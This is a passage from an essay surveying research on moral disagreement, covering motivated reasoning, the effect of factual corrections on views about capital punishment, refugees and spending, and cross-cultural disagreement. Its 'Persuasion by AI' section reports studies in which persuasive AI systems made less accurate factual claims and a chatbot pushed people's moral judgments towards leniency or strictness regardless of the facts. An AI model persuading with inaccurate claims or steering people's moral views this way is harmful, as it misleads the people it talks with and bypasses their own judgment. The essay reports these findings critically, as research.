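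Barron and colleagues said in their 2021 working paper that values influence beliefs. In the published version, they more cautiously attribute the effect to *thinking about* values, which is all the experiment varied. A person who has just said that abortion should be legal may want her next answers to look consistent. She may also be reminded that these are party issues and answer as a loyal Democrat would, in which case party loyalty explains her answer better than her values do. The shift in beliefs didn't carry over into what people did, since the two groups gave similar amounts to related charities at the end.

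A third group knew from the start that they would be dividing three dollars between themselves and each charity. They could have excused themselves from giving by deciding, for example, that animals feel little pain, but their beliefs did not shift on average. Barron and colleagues suggest that deep values distort beliefs more than money does. Three dollars is a weak test of that, especially since many participants gave less than one dollar without needing an excuse. Personal advantage may well distort moral judgment when more is at stake.

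### Beliefs that mark membership

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks people's reasoning about subjects like gun crime or the climate favours their group's beliefs, even though these might be false, because people have more to lose by disagreeing with the group than by being wrong. If an ordinary citizen is wrong about climate change, her mistake makes no difference to the climate, because her vote and her shopping are too small to matter. But if she disagrees with her friends and colleagues about it, she may lose their trust, and perhaps even her job. This kind of motivated reasoning, which keeps a person's factual beliefs in line with those of a group she belongs to, is called *identity-protective cognition*.

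Kahan, Peters and colleagues stress in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) that partisan disagreement over facts is rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. People come under pressure to believe what their side believes only when a factual claim has become a sign of which side someone is on. Going along with their side then makes sense for each of them, but the public as a whole fails to agree on facts that everybody needs to choose good policies.

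A more familiar explanation is that the public does not understand science well enough. If so, Democrats and Republicans who are good with numbers should agree with each other more than those who are not. If people are instead protecting their identities, being good with numbers may just make them better at defending what their group believes.

To find out which was right, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a short numeracy test and a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, the experiment tested a new cream for skin rashes. The table below gives the numbers they used. I added the last column, which participants had to work out for themselves.

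| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6% |

Comparing the percentage who got better in each group shows that people who used the cream were *less* likely to recover. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. One is to notice that far more people got better than got worse with the cream (223 against 75), which ignores the people who had no cream. The other is to notice that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107), which ignores that the group with the cream was more than twice as large. For other participants, they swapped the headings "better" and "worse", so that the cream was effective but both shortcuts suggested it was not.

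The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun control. The rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen. Kahan and colleagues explained that a ban might reduce crime by taking weapons off the street, or increase it by leaving law-abiding people less able to defend themselves. Again, half of these participants saw the headings swapped.

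With the skin cream, numerate people did substantially better than others, and politics made no difference. With the gun ban, people did worse overall, and they tended to answer correctly only when the correct answer suited their politics. Liberal Democrats mostly got it right when the numbers showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans mostly got it right when the numbers showed that it increased crime. The most numerate people on each side were further apart than the least numerate.

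Here is how this could happen. A numerate liberal looks at the table above with "crime fell" in place of "rash got better". Using the shortcut, she concludes that the ban works. She expected and hoped for that answer, so she doesn't check it and gets it wrong. If the headings are swapped, the shortcut leads her to think that the ban increases crime, so she looks again, calculates the percentages and finds that it works. A conservative who is equally good with numbers does the reverse. Someone who can't do the calculation tends to fall for the shortcut either way, so his politics affect his answer less.

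A philosophical critique, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), argues that Kahan's own explanation of the numeracy effect involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. In the example, the liberal's politics affect only whether she calculates, and when she does, she calculates correctly. I think checking only the unwelcome results is still a biased way to handle evidence, but it is a different fault from twisting numbers one has understood, and it may have a different remedy.

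### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

Kahan's result became famous because it implied that educating people could make political disputes about facts worse. Early attempts to repeat it mostly seemed to succeed. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four attempts, including a direct repetition by Kahan and Ellen Peters with 1,596 people and an Australian study of 504 people that used climate change instead of guns.

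The blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* reproduces a dispute about an early attempt to replicate the numeracy effect. Two researchers reported in a 2017 conference paper that the attempt had failed. Kahan objected that their sample was too small, and varied too little in numeracy and politics, to show the effect even if it was real. The lead author agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Her co-author stood by the report, partly because each participant had done several problems, and said that it had left him with less faith in the general rule. Kahan had the better argument. A commenter gave the sample as 55 people, few of them conservatives, and a study like that can't show much about how numeracy affects each side.

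His reply works less well against the larger studies that followed. Connor and colleagues gave 746 people, most of them British, a table about whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalisation. People again did better when the right answer suited their outlook, but the more numerate were no more polarised than the less numerate. The researchers had planned for 1,600 people but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then studied a large probability sample of Americans, drawn at random from the population instead of from volunteers, and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

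*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviews the later studies. Several teams, including Persson and colleagues (2021), again found that people read politically charged tables less accurately than neutral ones. In one of these studies, by Lind and colleagues, 69.3% of people answered correctly when the right answer suited their beliefs, and 50.5% when it did not. But neither Lind's team nor Baker and colleagues (2020) found that numerate people were more biased. A study by Strömbäck and colleagues is an exception.

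Gustafsson and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. In their first experiment, 974 non-Muslim British residents each read one table, either about the skin cream or about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for Islamic extremism. They answered once, then saw the same table again with instructions for working out the answer. The instructions reduced the bias on the prayer-room table only slightly. In a second experiment, putting the percentages in the table reduced the bias substantially. Baker's team had earlier tried making the numbers more lopsided, which did little to reduce the bias, but their participants still had to work out the proportions.

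Many people apparently read the percentages correctly, though one would expect them to find a way to misread those too if they were determined to protect their group's beliefs. It seems they had fallen back on what they already believed because the calculation was hard and little depended on getting it right.

### Different starting points

A more basic doubt about this line of research is that unbiased people who start with different beliefs can reasonably still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, shows why. Suppose Carol thinks there is an 80% chance that a gun ban would reduce crime, and Dan thinks there is a 20% chance. They then hear from a source they both know to be right two times out of three that it would. This report should double the odds each of them gives to the claim. Carol's odds go from 4 to 1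 up to 8 to 1, or about 89%, and Dan's go from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 2, or about 33%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but Dan still thinks the ban probably wouldn't reduce crime.

After five such reports, each from an independent source, Dan would be at 89% and Carol above 99%. So different starting points alone can't keep two people in disagreement forever if the evidence keeps coming and they trust it equally. But they may not trust it equally, and that can be reasonable even when it looks like bias. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which Kahan told some people that those who accept climate change score higher on a test of open-minded thinking, and others that sceptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. If you already have reason to think that climate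 sceptics are closed-minded, you would be right to doubt a test on which they come out as the open-minded ones, just as you would doubt a thermometer that reads 30 degrees in the snow.

Tappin and colleagues point out that political identity and prior belief usually go together. When Kahan swapped the headings on the gun table, he changed both whether the result suited people's politics and whether it agreed with what they already thought about guns, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

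They designed two studies to get round this. In the first, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half the statements favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans, and half of each set were in fact true. After each rating, participants saw TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal would be correct two times out of three. Later they rated all the statements again. Because the researchers knew each person's starting belief and the reliability of the signal, they could calculate what that person should now believe, as with Carol and Dan, and check whether the person's actual answer was politically biased. The researchers also gave everyone the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how analytically people think. More analytic people ended up *closer* to the correct answer, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased.

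Kahan could fairly object that a clever partisan can't find a flaw in a one-word signal like TRUE, as she might in a study of handgun bans. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that they had to simplify the information to make the calculation possible. But what people say about evidence doesn't always show what they come to believe. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than others of research linking coffee to a disease in women, yet substantially raised their estimates of their own chance of getting it.

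The Bayesian account does not justify every response in these studies. Participants in Kahan's experiment had to say what the table showed, not whether gun bans work. Someone with excellent reasons to believe in gun control should still be able to see that 74.8% is less than 83.6%, and can then decide that the study was a fluke. If she misreads the table, she has made a mistake, though the Bayesian account offers a more innocent explanation of it. An accountant who rechecks totals only when they surprise her will make errors that lean towards what she expected, even if she has no wish for any particular total. The account also has difficulty explaining the effect of Liu and Ditto's essays, which gave readers no evidence about deterrence to interpret.

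I would therefore separate two claims that are often made together. Studies in several countries support the claim that people's moral and political commitments are associated with biased readings of the facts, although it is often unclear whether the bias comes from loyalty or just from prior expectations. The evidence that cleverness makes the bias worse is much weaker. In American surveys, the best-educated and most numerate partisans do disagree most about the dangers of climate change and several other factual questions, but they may simply have read more, and mostly from their own side.

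### Consequences for measuring the factual share

When values shape factual beliefs, the factual share of moral disagreement is harder to measure. In the earlier example, Ben opposed the speed limit because he expected it to prevent only 2 injuries a year. Suppose he once expected 4, but hates being told how fast to drive, and talked himself down to 2 by attending to the reports he liked. If the limit adds 18,000 hours to drivers' travel time, the counterfactual test still makes the dispute look factual, because Ben would support the limit if he expected it to prevent 4 injuries. But his forecast came from his dislike of being told what to do, and he will still have that dislike when the traffic study arrives. He may reject the study, or accept it but greatly raise his estimate of the time drivers lose. An investigator who counts this as a factual disagreement will overestimate how much evidence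 can do to resolve it.

Surveys have the same problem. In the experiment by Barron and colleagues, asking about values first made the factual gap between left and right about three quarters larger, so two surveys could report different amounts of factual disagreement only because they asked their questions in a different order. The podcast study of arguments about AI sorted premises by their content, so if a guest had adopted a forecast because it suited his values, the models would still have classified it as a forecast.

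People adjust the values they report as well as their factual beliefs, so the true factual share is not necessarily lower than such studies suggest. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018), in *What is right is right*, describe a 2009 experiment in which people decided whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred. Liberals who were asked whether to kill a Black man to save members of the New York Philharmonic tended to refuse, on the grounds that killing a person is never justified. Liberals were significantly more willing to kill a white man to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Conservatives treated the two orchestra cases more evenly, but in another study they excused civilian deaths more readily when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did. Anyone who recorded "killing is never justified" as a basic value of those liberals would have overestimated how much of their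 disagreement with others came from values.

Researchers can easily reduce the distortion by asking about facts before values and by giving people percentages instead of raw counts. Neither step will help much with someone like Ben, who settled on his forecast years before the survey.

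## Do moral views change when factual beliefs are corrected?

If a moral verdict depends on a false factual belief, correcting the belief should change the verdict. Researchers can test this by giving the correct information to randomly chosen people and comparing their verdicts with those of people who did not receive it. Random selection keeps people's values from affecting who receives the correction, whereas in an ordinary survey, people may have adopted their factual beliefs to suit their values. Capital punishment is a good subject for such tests because a common argument for it depends on the claim that it lowers murder rates.

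### The deterrence argument

The factual premise of the deterrence argument for the death penalty is that executing murderers stops other people from committing murder. Its value premise is that the state should save innocent people when it can, even if it has to kill guilty ones. A *retributivist*, who thinks murderers deserve to die whatever the effect on others, does not rely on either premise.

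It is hard to find out whether executions deter murder. Researchers compare murder rates in neighbouring American states with and without the death penalty, or in one state before and after a change in the law. But executions are rare, and murder rates rise and fall for many other reasons. The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies did not show whether the death penalty increases murder, reduces it or has no effect. Someone correcting a supporter's belief in deterrence could therefore accurately say that it is unproven, but not that it is false.

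In a survey published in 1983, the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty whether they would change their minds if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Most said they would not. In *Hardening of the Attitudes* (1994), Gross and Ellsworth concluded from two decades of research that factual information is generally irrelevant to people's attitudes to the death penalty, and that people know this about themselves.

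Public opinion over time seems to fit that conclusion. University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995) reports that nearly three quarters of Americans favoured capital punishment, up from 47% in 1966, although belief in deterrence had been falling. People most often gave retribution as their reason. But crime had risen too, and support might have grown even more if people had kept believing in deterrence. Radelet and Akers, who surveyed experts on the question, thought much of the support for capital punishment did rest on the belief that it deters crime.

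People may also be bad at predicting how they would respond to evidence. A supporter of the death penalty who is asked to suppose that executions deter nobody may suspect a trap and insist that she would still support it. Researchers have to show her some evidence to find out whether she would.

### The Stanford experiment

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half firmly for capital punishment and half firmly against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not, along with criticisms of both. Supporters thought the study that found deterrence was much better conducted, while opponents preferred the other. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become less so. Many researchers took this to mean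 that giving people facts about a moral dispute drives them further apart.

The experiment had two weaknesses. The students reported how much they thought their views had changed, which may differ from how much their views did change. All of them also read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2018) set out to fix both problems in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

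Guess and Coppock gave the same mixed evidence to 118 people online and, using the original methods, got the same pattern. They also randomly assigned other people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. Several other teams have repeated the Stanford experiment while measuring attitudes directly before and after, and none found that people moved apart. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a 2014 paper on video game violence, reports that actual attitudes moved closer together, if anything.

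There was a sign of this even in 1979. When the students had seen only a study's result, and not yet its methods or critics, both sides reported more support for the death penalty after the study that found a deterrent effect and less after the other study. People can apparently shift their views towards evidence they dislike, as the coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment did.

Guess and Coppock also found no backlash over the minimum wage or gun control. They ran the gun experiment on about 2,100 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings were strong. (Their later *Errata* replaces a misprinted table but leaves the finding unchanged.) These results are averages, so a few people may have moved against the evidence, but backlash does not seem to be the usual response. A well-known study seemed to show that white Americans supported executions more after learning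 that they fall disproportionately on Black people, but Butler, Nyhan and colleagues failed to reproduce this in the two studies reported in *Revisiting white backlash*.

Even without backlash, facts may change moral verdicts only a little. In *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019) compared two ways of arguing against the death penalty with 405 participants. One group read statistics on topics such as deterrence and cost. The other read arguments that the usual reasons for executions conflict with people's other beliefs, such as the belief that cost should not decide whether a person lives or dies.

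Agreement with three statements in favour of the death penalty fell by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among participants who read the statistics, and by 0.25 among those who read about inconsistency. The statistics group also ended up less supportive of capital punishment in general. The difference between the groups was smallest on retribution, as one would expect if murder rates don't affect what murderers deserve. Miske and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so part of each fall may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. But the gap between the two groups is hard to reconcile with the view that facts are irrelevant.

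### Corrections about refugees

Some facts change people's policy views and others do not, even on the same issue. In *Misperceptions about Refugee Policy*, Thorson and Abdelaaty (2022) asked some of their 2,565 American participants about outcomes. The median guesses were that refugees make up 19% of the population (the true figure was 0.06%) and that 19% of refugees depend on welfare (the true figure was 6%). Other participants answered questions about procedures, such as who qualifies as a refugee and whether refugees undergo background checks. Half of each group then saw the correct answers, and a control group saw neither questions nor answers.

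The correct answers about procedures raised support for refugees by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, roughly the difference between Independents and Democrats. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans. The correct answers about outcomes had no effect, which matches several earlier experiments on immigration.

Thorson and Abdelaaty suggest that people interpret outcomes in a partisan way because they look for a politician to blame or credit. A simpler explanation is that facts about procedures and facts about outcomes bear on different values. Someone who already thinks persecuted people deserve protection has a reason to help refugees once she learns that they must have fled persecution, and that poverty at home is not enough. She can't work out whether refugees deserve help from learning that there are fewer of them than she supposed. In support of this explanation,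 people who saw the answers about procedures mentioned persecution more often and terrorism less often when asked what came to mind about refugees.

It is also unclear how much people learned about outcomes. At the end of the survey, those who had seen the correct answers got an average of 1.2 of 3 questions right, compared with 0.7 for those who had not. Many people who had seen the answers still held false beliefs, so their unchanged attitudes are weak evidence that the true figures don't matter.

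### Facts and ideals

*Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (Rekker, 2024) compares the parties' disagreement over facts with their disagreement over ideals. Rekker surveyed 2,253 Americans, of whom 2,054 went on to the main questions after a short maths test. On defence, for example, he asked what share of the federal budget goes to the military, what share should go to it, and whether spending should rise or fall.

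The table shows how far answers moved towards the Republican position, on average, with each step along a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican.

| Issue | Ideals | Factual beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the richest tenth as a multiple of the poorest tenth's | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Immigrants and their children as a percentage of the population | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| Percentage certainty that humans are the main cause of climate change | 2.4 | 8.8 |
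| Defence as a percentage of the federal budget | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The parties differed much more over the facts than over ideals on climate change, and only over ideals on immigration. For incomes and defence, the differences between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance. The climate "ideal" is also odd because it was the certainty people thought necessary to justify government action.

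Rekker gave one group the correct figures before asking for their ideals and policy attitudes. This narrowed the party gap in ideals on incomes and defence, but did not narrow the gap in policy attitudes on any of the four issues.

The defence answers suggest a reason. Both parties greatly overestimated military spending and wanted it to be lower than they thought it was. Someone who thinks the military gets 30% of the budget and would prefer 20% should call for more spending on learning that the true figure is 11%, if 20% is what she really values. But people who saw the true figure gave ideal shares about 8 percentage points lower than the control group did, and were no more supportive of raising spending. They seem to have kept the view that the military gets too much and adjusted their ideal percentage to fit.

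This can be reasonable. Few people know what 20% of the federal budget would buy, so current spending is a sensible guide to how much is enough. But people's ideal percentage then depends partly on what they believe about current spending, which makes it a poor measure of a basic value. We therefore cannot use Rekker's comparison to determine how much of the parties' disagreement is about values.

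He also tried *priming*, which meant asking people for their factual beliefs before their policy attitudes, so that those beliefs would be fresh in their minds. This avoids the pressure of a correction. If factual beliefs drive policy attitudes, priming should push the parties' attitudes further apart, but it did not do so on any issue. It increased ill feeling between the two sides on defence spending and reduced it on climate change.

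### Giving people more to learn

Most of these corrections took only a few minutes to read. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) instead paid people to learn many facts about gun control, some favourable to each side. According to the Israeli news agency TPS-IL, more than 1,000 Americans took part, and a month later they still remembered the facts and held more moderate views. This is good evidence that facts can change policy views. But moderate views are not necessarily more correct, and a balanced set of facts may lead people to infer that the right answer lies somewhere in the middle.

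Longer training has also changed factual beliefs that short corrections did not. Just before the 2024 presidential election, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues gave some of 871 Republicans about 24 lessons on election security and claims of fraud, with an AI tutor available to explain the material (*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*). A control group had the same kind of training on the three branches of government. The election lessons raised confidence in American elections by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least two weeks.

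Whether an election was honest is a factual question, so this experiment cannot show that people's moral judgments would change too. It does show that people may keep a belief after a brief correction but give it up after a longer one, even if the belief has become part of their political identity.

Facts may still be a poor way to win an opponent's *respect*. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) found that people had more respect for opponents who based their views on a personal experience of harm, such as a child hit by a stray bullet, than for those who cited statistics. The researchers deliberately did not examine whether either approach changed anyone's mind.

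### Persuasion by AI

AI systems can change people's policy views in conversation, though not always with true claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) randomly matched people with an AI or a human persuader to discuss one of ten British policies, while a control group talked to an AI about something neutral. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. In another study, the AI raised nearly three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

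Such experiments show that a conversation can change a verdict, but not that accurate information caused the change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by the same research group, tested many models and rhetorical strategies on political issues. The models persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, but the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A voter who changes her mind after such a conversation may therefore have replaced one false belief with another.

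AI can also shift judgments about individual acts. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. When someone's rating was above the midpoint of five, a chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. When it was below five, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes lasted at least two weeks.

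The chatbot chose a side based on the person's rating, regardless of the facts about the act, so there is no reason to think the new judgments were better informed. The changes may also be smaller than they look. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but their control scenarios do little to confirm this because those ratings started near the middle.

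### Why a correction might change nothing

When people keep a moral view after receiving a correction to a related factual belief, there are three likely explanations. The belief may never have supported the view. They may have relied on the belief, then found a new reason after giving it up. Or the correction may have been too weak to change the belief much.

If a correction persuades few people, a study can miss a real dependence of moral views on factual beliefs. Suppose 30 of every 100 supporters of the death penalty rely on deterrence alone, and a one-page summary of the evidence convinces a fifth of those 30 that they were wrong about deterrence. Only 6 of the 100 supporters will change sides, which a small experiment could easily fail to detect. Researchers can check whether a correction was too weak by measuring how much the factual belief changed and by giving some people much more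 evidence than others. Rekker did not ask people for their beliefs after giving them the correct figures, so his results don't show how many accepted the figures.

If a person's factual belief has changed a great deal but their moral verdict hasn't, researchers need to know whether the person has found a new reason for the verdict. They can ask supporters of a punishment how much deterrence, cost and retribution each matter to them, correct the belief about deterrence for half of them, and then ask everyone again. If retribution becomes more important to the corrected group than to the others, some of that group have probably found a new reason. If it doesn't, deterrence may never have mattered much to them. People's reports of their reasons are not always reliable, but the comparison at least shows whether the correction changed what they say.

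Another design divides people into four groups and corrects beliefs about deterrence in the first, cost in the second, both in the third and neither in the fourth. Someone who replaces deterrence with cost as their reason for supporting executions will keep supporting them after either correction alone, but may stop after both. Someone who relied on both reasons from the start would respond the same way, so researchers also need the list of reasons people gave beforehand to distinguish the two.

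Participants also differ in which facts matter to them, so a single correction will leave many of their reasons unaddressed. *Confronting core issues*, a 2024 article on attitude polarisation, uses experiments tailored to the issues that matter most to each participant. An AI could tailor corrections in conversation, discussing deterrence with one supporter of the death penalty and wrongful convictions with another. Researchers would have to check that its claims are accurate and give a control group equally long conversations about something else.

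## Does any moral disagreement remain when the facts are agreed?

People who still disagree after a factual correction may differ about other facts, or some of them may be biased or reasoning badly. *Radical* disagreement is disagreement that would remain even if everyone were fully informed, unbiased and reasoning well. The more of it there is, the less agreement better information and clearer thinking could produce. Philosophers also care about it because it may bear on whether there are moral truths.

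### Mackie's argument and the realist reply

The philosopher John Mackie argued in 1977 that there are no objective moral values. One of his reasons, the *argument from relativity*, starts from the fact that moral codes vary between societies, periods and classes. Mackie accepted that scientists disagree too, and that their disagreement doesn't show there are no scientific facts. But he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, while moral codes differ because people live in different ways. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

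The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation could be correct even if there are moral facts. Disagreement counts against moral realism only with a further premise, such as the philosopher David Wiggins's claim that if something is true, people will come to agree on it under favourable circumstances. Radical disagreement then becomes a problem for realists. If informed and unbiased people would still disagree about the death penalty, either there is no truth about it or careful inquiry can't find it. Realists can accept that a few moral questions have no definite answer, but most don't want to say that moral truths in general can't be discovered.

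Many realists reply that most moral disagreement is not radical. Richard Boyd noted that moral disputes often depend on disputes about non-moral facts. Michael Smith thought that many come from the same kinds of distortion that cause disagreement in science. David Brink stressed that most people have not reflected on their moral beliefs systematically. Derek Parfit added that people have reasoned about ethics without religion for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

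These are all plausible explanations of moral disagreement, but they are easy to overuse. Almost any two people who disagree about a moral question also differ in some factual belief or have some interest at stake, so a realist can almost always find such a difference. It explains the disagreement only if removing it would change at least one person's verdict.

### One act or two?

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that people who seem to judge the same act differently often understand it as different acts. Duncker's main example, described in Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, is lending money at interest. In biblical times this was the sin of usury, but today hardly anyone objects to it. Duncker explained that people in early societies generally borrowed because they were in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, people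 borrow to invest in profitable production, so it seems fair for the lender to share the profit. Duncker concluded that there are "two different meanings of money-lending each of which receives its specific valuation". Someone who thinks it wrong to exploit the needy could condemn the ancient loan and approve of the modern one.

The example works well because the two meanings rest on a factual difference in what borrowers do with the money. It also fits the fact that many people who are content to pay mortgage interest object to expensive loans to desperate people.

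Duncker's general hypothesis was that people value an act differently only when it means different things to them. This is harder to test, because the act may mean different things to them only because they have different values. A retributivist, for example, may see an execution as justice, while an opponent sees it as a killing. Ragsdale's own research has the same difficulty. He asked people to explain the values they had ranked in a survey, and found that those who ranked equality high tended to mean something different by it from those who ranked it low. Someone might rank equality last because she takes it to mean identical incomes for everyone, or she might describe it that way because she already dislikes it. To test Duncker's hypothesis, researchers would have to find out what an act means to people without relying on whether they approve of it.

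### Brandt and the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought he had found a disagreement that Duncker's hypothesis could not explain. In 1954 he published a study of the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and adults did not object. Most white Americans would have called this cruel.

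Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. The Hopi might have thought, for example, that birds feel no pain or that animals who suffer are rewarded after death. He found no such belief, and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic attitudes.

He may have missed a factual disagreement. People can agree that birds feel pain but disagree about how much, and an interviewer who asks only whether birds feel pain won't notice. Also, adults who don't interfere with a children's game may think it slightly wrong but not worth a quarrel.

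Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea in 1997 to make a more general criticism. She argued that a practice gets its meaning from the culture around it, so an outsider can't be certain that he and the people he interviews are judging the same thing. On her view, this may make it impossible to show that two cultures disagree about basic values. Defenders of fieldwork have replied that a careful interviewer can learn what a practice means to people. They add that if Brandt could not tell what the game meant to the Hopi, a realist can't tell either, and so has no evidence that a difference in meaning explains the disagreement.

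### Honour in the American South

In *As a Matter of Fact*, Doris and Stich (2012) argue that philosophers should test their claims about human psychology against scientific research. With Alexandra Plakias, they have applied this approach to radical disagreement. One of their main examples comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who held that much of the American South has a *culture of honour*, in which a man must answer an insult with violence or lose his reputation.

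Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes two parts of Nisbett and Cohen's evidence. In surveys, white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified", and to think less of a man who did not respond violently. Nisbett and Cohen also wrote to employers, posing as a job applicant who either had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, or had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

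Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments at the University of Michigan, in which a man bumped into male students and insulted them. The table shows the average rise in cortisol, a hormone associated with stress.

| | Insulted | Not insulted |
|---|---|---|
| Students from the South | 79% | 42% |
| Students from the North | 33% | 39% |

The insult clearly affected the Southerners more, but a man can be furious at an insult and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The surveys and the letters to employers are therefore better evidence about moral judgments.

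Doris and Plakias thought this disagreement would probably survive under ideal conditions. Neither group seemed irrational, and Southerners do not appear to profit from being quick to fight. The two groups also seemed to agree about what counts as an insult, and their religious beliefs did not seem to differ in relevant ways.

Southerners and Northerners may still expect different things to happen to a man who backs down. Nisbett and Cohen traced the Southern culture of honour to settlers whose ancestors had herded animals in places where the law offered little protection against theft. A herder with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. If a Southerner today believes that a man who ignores one insult will soon suffer worse, he and a Northerner disagree partly about what will happen. If his prediction is correct in his own town but wrong in hers, they may have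 the same values and be judging different situations.

Other critics doubt that the two groups disagree about whether violence is permissible. Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, suggested that Southerners may just be more willing to forgive it. An employer can sympathise with a man who lost his temper and still think he acted wrongly.

Fitzpatrick's own objection is that the people in these studies gave quick, intuitive answers. He relies on a model that Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada, in which children unconsciously absorb their community's norms and later react to violations without knowing which norm they are applying. Many realists think we discover moral truths by a slower method called *reflective equilibrium*. We start with judgments about particular cases, look for principles that explain them, and revise both until they fit together and fit our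 other beliefs. Quick intuitions are only its starting point, so conflicting intuitions do not show that people would still disagree after using this method.

This is a good reason not to call the disagreement radical, but it gives us little reason to expect agreement. A thoughtful Southerner might conclude that honour is worth fighting for and a thoughtful Northerner that it isn't, and both could hold coherent beliefs.

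### Framing an innocent man

Doris and his colleagues gave another example, in which researchers did ask about factual beliefs. Kaiping Peng and others told Chinese students and American students of European descent about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, there will be a riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

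The groups did not differ significantly when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether a riot would have caused suffering. The story was imaginary, so neither group had anything to gain from its answer. The case is therefore a better candidate for radical disagreement than the honour studies. But two people can agree on both questions and still disagree about whether the truth will come out, or whether the town will trust its courts again.

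Fitzpatrick observes that both groups seemed to value individual liberty and peace in the community, but disagreed about how to trade one off against the other. He thinks such disagreements are arguably less troubling for realists. But they can still be disagreements about basic values. People who agree that liberty and peace are both good may disagree, even after learning all the facts, about how *much* each matters, and so about whether to frame the man.

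### How much do intentions count?

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest cross-cultural experiment on this subject, which tested whether people everywhere judge intentional wrongs more harshly than accidents. The experiment included 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small-scale farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Europe.

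Each participant heard one story about theft, one about poisoning a well, one about hitting someone and one about eating forbidden food. The stories varied in whether the person acted deliberately or by accident, or had a motive to do it or a motive not to. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

Across all ten societies, intent or motive multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher rating by about 5. The multiplier was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for forbidden food. Intent made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It made no significant overall difference among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

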